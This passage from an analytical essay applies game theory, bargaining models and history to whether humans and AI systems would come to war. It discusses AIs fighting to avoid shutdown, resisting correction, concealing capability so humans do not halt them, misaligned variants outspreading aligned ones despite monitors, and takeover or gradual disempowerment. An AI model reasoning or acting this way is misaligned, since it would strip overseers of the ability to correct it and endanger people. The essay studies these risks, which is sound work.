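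He assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If failure instead means shutdown, and trying lowers the machine's payoff by 1, the machine in the example above would need about a 52 per cent chance of success before fighting was worthwhile. A synthetic that wasn't sure of winning might therefore keep the peace even if it didn't care about humans.

Saklakov also keeps the risk of shutdown fixed at 1 per cent even when humans choose to trust the machine. If trust meant never switching it off, peace would be worth 100 to the machine and control at most 99, so it would have no reason to fight even if it could seize control without loss. It wants nothing that humans have and would fight only to avoid being shut down. Reassurance could therefore substitute for alignment in this model, but only if it were almost complete. If fighting reduced the machine's payoff by 1, humans would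 have to cut the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent in each period, and persuade the machine that they would never raise it again.

### Playing more than once

Repetition can rescue cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the parties play round after round, and that once either has cheated, neither ever cooperates again. A party that cheats gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), while cheating is worth 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

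3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. Patience helps here, although it made a deal harder to reach when one side expected a sudden shift in power.

A discount factor can also allow for the chance that the relationship will end. A party that valued next year as much as this one would still cheat if it thought each round was more likely than not to be the last. Expecting a war later therefore weakens the reason to keep the peace now. A known end date is worse because both sides would cheat in the final round. Neither would then have anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

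The threat of retaliation can discourage thefts, raids and broken agreements, but an attack that destroys the other side leaves nobody to retaliate. Repeated interaction may therefore do more to prevent small conflicts than to prevent the war of extermination that the finality premise describes.

Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs, the winner was tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. But when two such players meet and one mistakes a friendly move for a hostile one, they can keep punishing each other in turn. Baumann notes that more forgiving versions can do better because they stop the retaliation. Forgiveness lets peace recover from small shocks, but it doesn't drive the hazard of war towards zero, and it works only while both sides expect to need each other's good behaviour for a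 long time.

### Who punishes the offender

Parties made up of many individuals have a further problem, because somebody on one side will sooner or later harm somebody on the other. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), by James Fearon and David Laitin, asks how neighbouring ethnic groups usually live in peace despite such incidents. In their model, people know who is trustworthy in their own group but can't easily tell members of the other group apart. Organics dealing with a million copies of the same program would have this difficulty in an extreme form.

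Fearon and Laitin found two ways peace could hold. In the first, each group treats an offence by one outsider as an offence by all of them and stops cooperating with the whole group. Individuals take care not to start private quarrels because everyone knows they would escalate. The Nuer of what is now South Sudan lived partly under a threat of this kind. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied them in the 1930s, thought that fear of a blood feud was the main protection for a person's life and property.

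Two groups can stay at peace if each expects the other to punish its own offenders, and so doesn't retaliate. Under the Ottoman Empire's millet system, for example, Christian and Jewish communities ran many of their own courts, and the authorities dealt with them through their religious leaders.

Peace kept by fear of a spiral and peace kept by policing within groups look the same from outside as long as nobody misbehaves. The spiral fails far more badly, because a single offence, or a false report of one, can end all cooperation between the groups. If organics and synthetics had a million dealings a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an offence, a peace that relied on fear of a spiral would have about a 63 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Policing within groups limits the damage to the offender. Saklakov conjectures that one AI with something to gain from fighting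 could draw all the others into conflict, but this is much less likely if the other AIs are willing to stop it.

To police their own members, synthetics would have to do more than stay out of the fight. The agents that took no part in the Hugging Face intrusion policed the ones that did only if they tried to restrain or report them. Humans would have to prosecute people who destroyed synthetics, and juries might be reluctant to convict. It is unclear how to punish a program when identical copies of it go on running, though synthetics might be much better than humans at finding out which copy was guilty. Policing lowers the hazard only while both groups are willing and able to discipline their own members on behalf of outsiders.

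### Law without shared values

The two sides might live under one legal system instead of policing themselves separately. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people worry too much about whether future robots will have the right values. He pointed out that someone who had to move to another country would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they wanted and be safe from robbery, rather than survey the inhabitants' opinions. Hanson thought people should judge robots the same way. What robots want shouldn't matter much if they mostly get it by trading and settle disputes under a law that both sides accept.

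Hanson extended this to robots vastly more capable than humans. Humans would then be like pensioners who have retired abroad, with few skills to sell but property that the local law protects. He hoped that robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that humans would be safe if the same law covered both.

This proposal is attractive because it requires much less than alignment. Two people can obey the same contract law and agree about nothing else. But a law needs someone to enforce it, and once synthetics were much stronger than organics, the enforcers would be synthetics. They would have to believe that taking property from organics would endanger their own. That is plausible if the line between protected and unprotected owners is hard to draw, since any synthetic might then be the next to lose its property. However, biological and artificial beings are easy to tell apart,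 at least until people start replacing parts of their brains with artificial ones.

Law could lower the risk of war for a very long time if synthetics came to depend on rules that they couldn't change for organics alone. A legal system would come closer to this if organics held shares in the same companies as synthetics, or borrowed from the same banks, than if it recorded organics' property in a separate register. Even then, the protection would last only until someone found an easy way to separate the two groups' property and debts.

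### Rights to make contracts and own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop a version of the legal proposal in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that present law would put humans and moderately powerful AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI is its owner's property, and a company will want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's. The AI then has reason to resist, and to disable the police and the government as well, because they would side with the owner.

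Threatening the AI with legal penalties would achieve little, because it already expects the worst that humans can do to it. A right not to be deleted would help a little more, but not reliably. In one example, humans exploit an AI that has this right and the AI obeys, which gives humans a payoff of 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so there is no war. This peace depends on the exploitation, since the AI could get 5,000 by attacking humans if they left it alone. The peace is also fragile, because no division would satisfy both sides if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would also be tempted to take the right away, because honouring it leaves them worse off.

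Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to start a war would be worthless because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains that benefit both parties, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trade can continue indefinitely unless one side attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trading, more than it could have won by attacking.

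| Choices | Before AIs have rights | After AIs have rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| One attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, from trade |

The rights turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. This is an achievement if the numbers are roughly right, but the numbers leave out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. But if each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, endless trade at 3 a round is worth only 300, and no number of rounds is worth as much as an attack. Trade is worth more only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. That would require extraordinary patience if the parties traded once a year. If they traded every day and each day's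 trade was still worth 3, they could discount the future by just under 20 per cent a year and still prefer to trade.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after the rights are in place. If trade is worth only 5,001 to each side, neither should risk it without being 99.9 per cent sure that the other won't attack. At 6,000, a 50 per cent chance is enough, and at 15,000, about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein recognise that the two sides would still have to coordinate, and suggest that granting the rights could signal that humans mean to trade.

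On these figures, trade is unusual among the supports for peace because it can strengthen itself. The more the two sides expect to gain from each other, the less trust they need, so a growing economy could keep lowering the hazard even if neither side's character changed. But the protection trade provides can also weaken suddenly. If both sides learned that only 1,000 profitable rounds were left, future trade would be worth 3,000 and an attack 5,000, so the danger would begin well before trade ended.

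Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence involves only humans, and it doesn't show that trade can keep the peace for thousands of years.

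Like Goldstein's account of bargaining, the proposal leaves out AIs that could be sure of overpowering humanity. Salib and Goldstein would deny other AIs any general right to privacy, to improve themselves or to make unsupervised copies of themselves, because AIs that quickly became more numerous or capable could upset the payoffs. These limits seem prudent, but an AI that wanted those things would still have a conflict of interest with humans, and the conflict would grow if its trading partners became rich while it stayed the same.

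### Moving apart

Some conflicts end when the parties separate. If synthetics settled in cold, airless places and left the warm planets to organics, they might have nothing to fight over. A surprise attack over a long distance would also be slow and use a lot of resources. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than forty years to get from the Sun to the nearest star.

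Two sides that live far apart still have reason to fight if both want the same thing, such as all the light from one star, or if each fears what the other may become. Distance may even add to the fear, because news from the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive and neither side could quickly check whether the other was arming. They would also have less to trade, and policing or a shared court would be hard to run at that distance. If both kept expanding, they would eventually meet again at a new border.

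Distance could end the hazard permanently only on the largest scale. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and if that continues, nothing that leaves the Earth today can ever reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away. Two civilisations that far apart could never fight. But gravity will hold the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, so one side would have to leave for a much more distant galaxy, a journey of millions of years. It would also have to take everyone, because the hazard would remain if even a small group stayed behind.

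### How a stable peace can tip into war

Any peace between parties that stay within reach of each other has to survive their mistakes. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied what happens to stable arrangements when small random shocks never stop. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob developed the idea in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). In their model, players tend to choose whatever works best against the population's recent behaviour, but each has a small chance of doing something else. If a few players err, the others carry on and the arrangement recovers, but if enough err at once, the best choice changes for everybody and the whole population switches to a different arrangement.

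Suppose twenty communities, some organic and some synthetic, all play the assurance game with one another, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each has a 1 per cent chance every year of attacking by mistake. Peace remains the best choice as long as more than a third of the communities are peaceful, so it would stop being the best choice only if at least fourteen attacked by mistake in the same year. That would happen about once in 3 × 10²³ years, or about twenty trillion times the age of the universe.

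If a community caught off guard loses 3 instead of getting nothing, everyone still does best at peace, but keeping the peace now makes sense only if more than two thirds of the communities do so. Seven simultaneous mistakes are enough to start a general war, and the average wait for one falls to about 1.4 billion years. To return to peace, fourteen communities would have to stop fighting by mistake in the same year. If they all survived, they would therefore spend nearly all of a sufficiently long history at war, although all of them would prefer peace.

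Foster and Young call an arrangement stochastically stable if the population is still found in it in the long run, even as shocks become very small. Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed that in large populations playing games like these, the arrangement that lasts is the one that is safer against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, which need not be the one that is best for everyone. Peace passes this test in the first version of the example but not in the second. By the same test, peace in Salib and Goldstein's game lasts only if trade is worth more than 6,000 to each side, so 5,001 is not enough.

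In both versions the hazard is constant, so war is still certain eventually, but how long it takes to begin depends heavily on the details. The table starts from the second version and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Average wait for war |
|---|---|
| Twenty communities, 1% chance of a mistake | 1.4 billion years |
| Chance of a mistake rises to 5% | 29,000 years |
| Five communities instead of twenty | 1,000 years |
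| A shared fault, with a yearly chance of one in a million, makes seven attack at once | Just under a million years |

This kind of peace is safer with more independent communities, because more of them would have to fail at the same time to end it. It also depends on which communities deal with each other. The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that a population can switch from one pattern of behaviour to another much faster if each player deals mainly with a few neighbours, because a small cluster can convert the players next to it and spread from there.

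When war requires several mistakes at once, the hazard is also easier to reduce for good. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. If a single mistake could start a war, this decline would be too slow to prevent one. But if war takes seven independent mistakes, the yearly hazard falls roughly as the seventh power of the chance of each one, and the hazards for all future years add up to less than one in a billion.

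Synthetics may not make mistakes independently. Thousands of them could run copies of the same program, receive the same faulty update and misread the same signal in the same second. Seven mistakes would then be as likely as one, and for peace to last, the chance of a shared fault would have to fall fast enough that its sum over time is finite. Building AI systems that think in very different ways, as Goldstein proposes, would help here too.

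## What happens when one side no longer needs the other

Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. For now, humans and AI systems do. People supply the chips, electricity and money that the systems need, and rely on the systems for more and more of their work. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both partners are better off than they would be without each other. Economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies have all expressed versions of the hope that humans and machines will remain in a mutualism, however capable the machines become. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that this hope fails once the machines can manage without people, unless they also care about people.

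### Worse off without a fight

Suppose a farmer grows 100 sacks of grain a year, and a stronger neighbour moves in who could burn half the crop. A fight would leave the farmer with 50 sacks, so the farmer is better off handing over 40 and keeping 60. The neighbour also prefers 40 sacks to a burnt field. The deal is peaceful and no grain is wasted, but the farmer has 40 fewer sacks than before the neighbour came.

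Mohseni distinguishes a party's baseline, which is what it had without the other, from its disagreement point, which is what it would have if the two failed to agree. Biologists measure a mutualism against the baseline. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, which may be much lower if the other side can harm it. Fearon and Powell compared deals with wars, so their models don't show whether people who accept a deal were better off before they had anyone to bargain with.

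In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. A share x gives humans a welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how much they can do with what they have. Before the AI existed, humans had the whole unit and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. The AI's inventions raise s, so humans can reach the same welfare with fewer resources. If s is 5, they need only a fifth of the unit.

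The AI turns the rest into whatever it wants, and its capability, κ, is the amount it gets from each unit. It works at this rate only if humans receive enough to keep their labour and institutions going. Otherwise its output drops to a fraction θ of what it would have been. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence, and it ranges from 0, for an AI that can do nothing without people, to 1, for one that doesn't need them.

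Now suppose that the AI is half independent, that humans need only 5 per cent of the resources to keep working for it, and that a breakdown in relations would cost them half their former welfare. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer them hardly more than the welfare of 0.316 they would have after a breakdown, which takes about 7.6 per cent of the resources. The AI then produces 92 per cent of its maximum, compared with 50 per cent if it worked alone. Humans accept because refusing would gain them nothing, and their welfare is half what it was before they built the AI.

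### How long trade protects humans

An AI that cares nothing for people will give up resources only in return for help. If it keeps everything and works alone, it gets a fraction θ of its full output. If it gives humans a share x in return for their help, it gets 1 − x, so it gains from the partnership only if x is less than 1 − θ. Suppose humans need a fifth of the resources to live as well as before, and no more than that to keep working. Trade alone can then protect them only while θ is below 0.8. If θ is 0.7, any human share between 20 and 30 per cent leaves both sides better off than they would be apart. If θ is 0.9, the AI would never give up more than 10 per cent.

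The AI's capability cancels out of this condition because it multiplies what the AI produces with and without human help by the same factor. A highly capable AI that still needed people could therefore be a better partner for them than a less capable one that didn't.

Below the limit, some deals would benefit both sides, but humans may not get one. Mohseni calculated the outcome for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Both sides could have gained from trade in 62 per cent of them, but trade left humans better off in only 37 per cent, because in the other cases where both could have gained, the AI demanded too much. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities.

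Competition between AIs for human workers might raise the human share, but no AI would bid more than 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AIs become independent. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited. But trade will keep people as well off as before only if their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Smith acknowledges that if making more computing power takes only energy, it might be profitable to starve people and use the energy they would have consumed to make more of it.

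Humans could also protect themselves by being able to do damage. If an AI doesn't need their help, they can keep a share of the resources only if they could destroy more than that share of its output. Suppose they could do 10 units of damage and want to keep a fifth of the resources. That would work against an AI with a capability of 20, because 10 units is half its maximum output, but not against one with a capability of 100, because 10 units is only a tenth. Even when humans can protect themselves this way, Mohseni would not call the relationship a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

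### How much a machine would have to care

Once an AI needs no help and has no damage to fear, only alignment can keep humans at their baseline. In the model, alignment is the weight α, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human welfare. It gives the remaining 1 − α to its own output. Leaving humans the share x that they need reduces the AI's output by κx and raises their welfare from nothing to the baseline b, which is 0.632. The AI gains by this only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, so its alignment must be at least

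κx ÷ (κx + b)

The table shows the result when humans need a fifth of the resources. The last column gives the stricter requirement for an AI that can choose the division it likes best.

| Capability κ | Least alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

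The value of α depends on the units in which the model measures output and welfare, and Mohseni warns that a number such as 0.9 means nothing without them. Whatever the units, the requirement in the model approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows.

That claim assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable. As the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources must keep becoming more valuable to it, without limit, compared with the good the same unit would do for humans. Mohseni assumes this without trying to prove it. The assumption has some support, because more resources would advance almost any open-ended goal. But a machine whose only goal was to keep one city's trams on time would eventually have all the resources it could use. When Mohseni repeated the calculations with a goal whose value didn't grow with capability, none of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9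 or more, compared with about 42 per cent when the value did grow.

Growth might also greatly reduce the share of resources that humans need. The formula multiplies capability by this share, so if the AI becomes ten times as capable and people can live as well as before on a tenth of their earlier share, the requirement stays at 0.76. Mohseni accepts the arithmetic but doubts that needs can keep shrinking, because people require some land, food and energy however good their technology is. Growth also doesn't give a completely unaligned AI a reason to spare anyone.

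Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need humans less and bargain harder, and that a breakdown will hurt humans more and the AI less. These assumptions are plausible, but none of them follows from the model. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, for example, the AI might never stop needing people.

### When kindness is a handicap

Even if developers built AIs that were aligned enough, the population might not stay that way. Developers copy some systems and retire others. If each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, one that leaves a fifth of them to humans will grow more slowly than one that leaves nothing. Mohseni shows that misaligned variants spread unless the expected sanction on them is at least the share that aligned variants give up. A sanction here is any loss a variant suffers for being misaligned, including lost customers.

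If monitors catch misaligned variants 30 per cent of the time and take half their resources, those variants lose 15 per cent on average. Aligned variants give away 20 per cent, so even a tiny misaligned minority would take over. If monitors caught them half the time, their average loss would rise to 25 per cent and they would die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, every misaligned variant also means one fewer honest monitor. With these numbers, misaligned variants would take over once they made up more than a fifth of the population.

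A single very generous AI wouldn't solve the problem, because it would keep giving its resources away while the others grew, until it was too small to support humanity. This assumes variants that keep more of their resources will spread faster. Companies might instead copy the systems their customers trust most, and kindness could then be an advantage as long as those customers are human.

Some humans would be in a stronger position than others. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several groups, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if relations broke down. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population has such control and stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about the group at all. Everyone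 else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when the AI is only half independent. The gap comes from assuming that these people have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. Without that assumption, they too would need no alignment when the AI is half independent.

### Partners that stopped being useful

Biology seems to offer a strong objection to this, because some very unequal partnerships have lasted an extremely long time. Nearly all animals, plants and fungi depend on mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release most of its energy from food. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Both are true of mitochondria, because the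 host cell needs the energy they release and its nucleus now holds most of their genes.

One host, a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* that lives in the guts of animals, has lost its mitochondria. According to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, researchers who sequenced its genome looked for the proteins that mitochondria need and found none. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the loss in three related species and dates it to about 100 million years ago.

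In most complex cells, mitochondria help to make clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that could do this job. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* concludes that they probably did so before they lost their mitochondria, because a close relative has both the bacterial genes and a reduced form of mitochondrion. Tracking only how well the cell was doing would have given no warning of the loss, which is one reason to follow Mohseni's suggestion and track how much AI depends on people as well as what it can do.

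Horses are a closer comparison. Butler used them in 1863 to show how comfortably humans might live under the machines. Tractors and motor vehicles later took over their work, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules without anyone making war on them. People in rich countries now keep horses mainly for sport and company, so the survivors depend more on affection than on usefulness. Mohseni would call that a care mutualism, and adds that if humans survived as a domesticated species, they would do so on the AI's terms. People who hope for an equal partnership want to avoid that outcome.

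Neither case shows how often partnerships end. This group's loss of mitochondria is the only complete loss known in more than a billion years, even though an enormous number of species could have lost theirs. Some other partnerships break down more easily. Most land plants trade sugars for minerals with fungi in their roots, but *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* describes several lineages that gave up their ancestral fungi, including the cabbage family about 90 million years ago. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* notes that some lineages later regained fungal partners. They could do so because the fungi had survived on other plants, whereas humans might have no other partner.

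The fate of cheats in nature is also more encouraging than Mohseni's result on misaligned variants. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* reports that honest partners and cheats often persist side by side for very long periods, although evolutionary theory long suggested that partners which take the benefits and give little back should destroy a mutualism. A few selfish AIs might therefore do less harm than the model implies. This gives no reassurance about AIs becoming independent of humans, though. Evolution has rarely produced a replacement for mitochondria, while investors are paying AI companies to find a replacement for human work.

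### Would a machine that needs nothing leave people alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion beneath it, Barnett (2024) argued that humans might become safer as they lose importance. As AIs come to dominate the economy, they will be able to harm people more easily but will gain less by it, because people will no longer stand in their way. Barnett compared humans in that position with today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

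One objection is that humans wipe out wild animals they have nothing against by clearing their forests. Barnett replied that humans' position differs from that of wild animals in three ways. Humans can negotiate, trade and make agreements. AIs might want a rule against harming weaker minds because each of them could one day be the weaker mind, much as people protect the old because they expect to grow old. And humans might keep up by enhancing their own abilities.

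Steven Byrnes, a commenter, doubted that such a rule would hold. He argued that most people follow norms because they want to, and that AIs without that motive would follow one only if somebody powerful enforced it. The enforcers would also be tempted to break it, and the AIs could agree to stop applying it to humans while keeping it among themselves.

Byrnes also questioned the value of being able to negotiate, since a peaceful settlement with a much stronger party can amount to extortion. As war became less risky for the AIs, they would offer humans worse terms. Eventually they might offer a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides would still prefer that to a fight. Barnett answered that extortion would probably leave humans better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth, though he acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this. Mohseni's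 distinction points to a gap in this answer, because greater wealth increases what AIs could give, but an AI that doesn't care about humans will give only what humans can insist on.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that humans lose nothing in a breakdown if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. But people may also want the power to correct the AI when it goes wrong, and almost any AI with a goal has some reason to resist correction. Keeping that power would require some alignment even if the AI's goals were modest.

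The disagreement between Barnett and Byrnes comes down to two quantities in the model. By attacking, an AI that doesn't need humans would gain their share of the resources and lose the share of its own output that they can destroy. Barnett expects the gain to shrink, while Byrnes expects the loss to shrink. If both are right, peace depends on which shrinks faster. Humans who hold a fifth of the resources and can destroy only a tenth of the AI's output are in danger. If they held a millionth of the resources and could destroy a hundred-thousandth of the output, an AI that weighed only these gains and losses would leave them alone.

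Expansion into space would help avoid war, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and humans might need no more than that. But AIs will probably become independent of humans while they are still on Earth, where humans hold much of the resources within reach.

### Losing without a war

Humans could lose what they have without an AI attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does the work instead, wages stop, and so does much of the buying unless somebody redistributes the money.

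Governments also depend on their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States funded mainly by oil can be less responsive to the public, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by taxes from AI companies. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will obey. There was a limit to how cruel past regimes could be, because they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state run and defended by AI systems would not collapse for that reason.

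This can happen even if the AIs don't seek power or work together. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge falls behind its rivals. Some remedies may make matters worse. If a government supports everyone out of the profits from AI, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute kind, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming and every transaction might be legal and voluntary. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

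This outcome is no more inevitable than war. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while humans lose power. People losing their livelihoods might interrupt this process by voting, striking or rioting while they still have some leverage. That could save them, or it could turn a peaceful decline into a violent conflict. Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies gaining from the change would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the change.

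*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes a "conditional mutualism under governance", in which AI systems rely on humans for things like data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and rules stop either side from exploiting the other. In Mohseni's terms, this would protect humans by limiting the AI's independence. But robots could eventually provide the energy and maintenance, and permission matters only while humans can withhold it. Mohseni adds that if the rules still hold after humans lose their leverage, an AI must be enforcing them or they must be part of the AI's own design. Either way, humans would again be relying on alignment.

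A proof that organics and synthetics would never fight would therefore rule out only one way for organics to lose, and perhaps not the most likely one.

### Does inequality make war less likely?

Extreme inequality of power makes war less likely partly by definition, because war requires sustained violence between two organised parties. If synthetics killed every human in an afternoon, before anyone could resist, that would be a massacre, and a count of wars would not include it.

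There are also reasons to expect less fighting. Humans with no chance of winning would gain nothing by starting a war, and they would have no further loss of power to prevent. The two sides could hardly disagree about who would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest before it became a threat, so even a desperate population might never organise a revolt. If the imbalance were permanent, the hazard of war could well fall fast enough for peace to last forever, contrary to the persistence premise.

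All these reasons apply to the weaker side. Inequality removes one of the stronger side's reasons for restraint, because it would lose little by attacking. Whether it attacks then depends on whether it wants anything the weaker side still has and whether it cares what happens to that side.

The period before the inequality is complete may be the most dangerous. Mohseni models this period in two stages, and humans can stop the development of more independent AI after the first. They will stop it if they expect to be worse off in the second, and the commitment problem can then prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In one example, when the AI has no alignment, humans stop in 65 per cent of the possible situations when continuing could have benefited both. Raising its alignment to 0.8 increases this to 86 per cent, because a moderately kind AI gives people a more comfortable present and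 so more to lose. The problem disappears only when alignment passes about 0.995.

Humans could stop an AI's development without violence, but an AI that expected to be stopped would have a reason to hide its strength. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and concealment takes little effort and is likely enough to work, every highly capable AI will conceal its ability, including the aligned ones. The result also requires that highly capable AIs are not too common, since otherwise humans would not trust any of them. Humans could then lose their leverage without noticing, or attack an opponent they wrongly believed to be weak.

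Inequality might not last either. If humans kept up by enhancing themselves, as Barnett suggests, they would regain some bargaining power, but also the ability to fight, so the risk of war would rise again.

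## What history shows about unlike groups

Organics and synthetics have not lived together long enough to leave much of a record. The nearest evidence comes from unlike groups of humans, such as masters and slaves, invaders and the people they invaded, rising and established states, and, in one case, two human species. None is a close match, but we can use each to test part of the inevitability argument if the group standing in for the synthetics shares the trait that part depends on.

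### Servants and masters

People who believe that created servants always rebel are describing something like slavery, with the synthetics as the slaves. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves all his adult life, made a similar argument in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785). He thought that if Virginia freed its slaves and they stayed, white prejudice and black memories of injury would cause convulsions that would probably "never end but in the extermination of the one or the other race".

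The best figures on how often slaves rebelled come from the ships that carried them across the Atlantic. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, the economic historian David Richardson found 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860 in records of more than 27,000 voyages, or about 1.5 revolts per hundred voyages. He also found 93 attacks from the shore. Because the records have gaps, Richardson thinks the true figure for the eighteenth century may have been as high as one ship in ten. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* puts the rate at about 2 per cent.

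The Dutch records suggest why the estimates differ so much. Meijboom (2023), in *A dreadful routine*, found revolts, foiled plots or escapes in only 53 of 1,251 Dutch entries in the main database of voyages, or about 4 per cent. An earlier historian, Johannes Postma, found uprisings on 11 of 58 voyages by a single company in Middelburg, nearly one in five. That company's archive survives complete, so patchier records elsewhere probably omit many revolts. The company may also have been unusual. Four of its ships account for 14 recorded cases, which Meijboom traces to a small circle of captains who had learned the trade together.

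Few revolts on slave ships succeeded. Taylor (2009), in *If We Must Die*, examined nearly five hundred and found that crews crushed most quickly. The historian David Eltis told USA Today Network's *Shipboard revolt* that captives seized about 40 ships and returned to Africa in three centuries of the trade. If there were about 36,000 voyages, as Meijboom's figures imply, that is about one voyage in 900. Slavery and Remembrance's *A Guide to Sites, Museums, and Memory* describes one exception, the *Clare*, whose captives drove off the crew in 1729 and landed free on the Gold Coast.

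The rarity of revolts on slave ships doesn't show that captives accepted their position. Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, argue that all the captives would have gained from a successful revolt, but each had reason to let others take the risk because crews tortured and killed conspirators. Across 5,946 voyages, they found that revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives, where it was harder to hang back unnoticed. A shared language and culture also helped captives organise, so captains deliberately bought people from different regions. Goldstein's proposal to build AI systems that think in very different ways is a similar precaution, since copies of one program would lack the differences that made it harder for captives to organise.

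Richardson (2017), in *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, puts more weight on where the captives came from. He finds large differences between African regions and attributes them to the regions' politics rather than to lax crews. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one the danger of revolt varied a great deal among people who were all slaves.

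Revolts also made slavery more expensive, because traders doubled their crews to prevent them. Richardson estimates that resistance saved about a million people from being shipped across the Atlantic. This was an armed peace of the kind Powell describes, in which one side pays year after year to suppress the other.

On land, historians have identified more than a hundred armed slave rebellions in the Americas, according to the French national library's *Slave uprisings in french colonies*. Most involved a few dozen people, and about fifteen involved a thousand or more. Historians have also found a similar number of plots that never led to a revolt, but that figure is less reliable. Marques points out in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery* that most confessions to such plots came from people under torture, and that frightened whites probably invented some of them.

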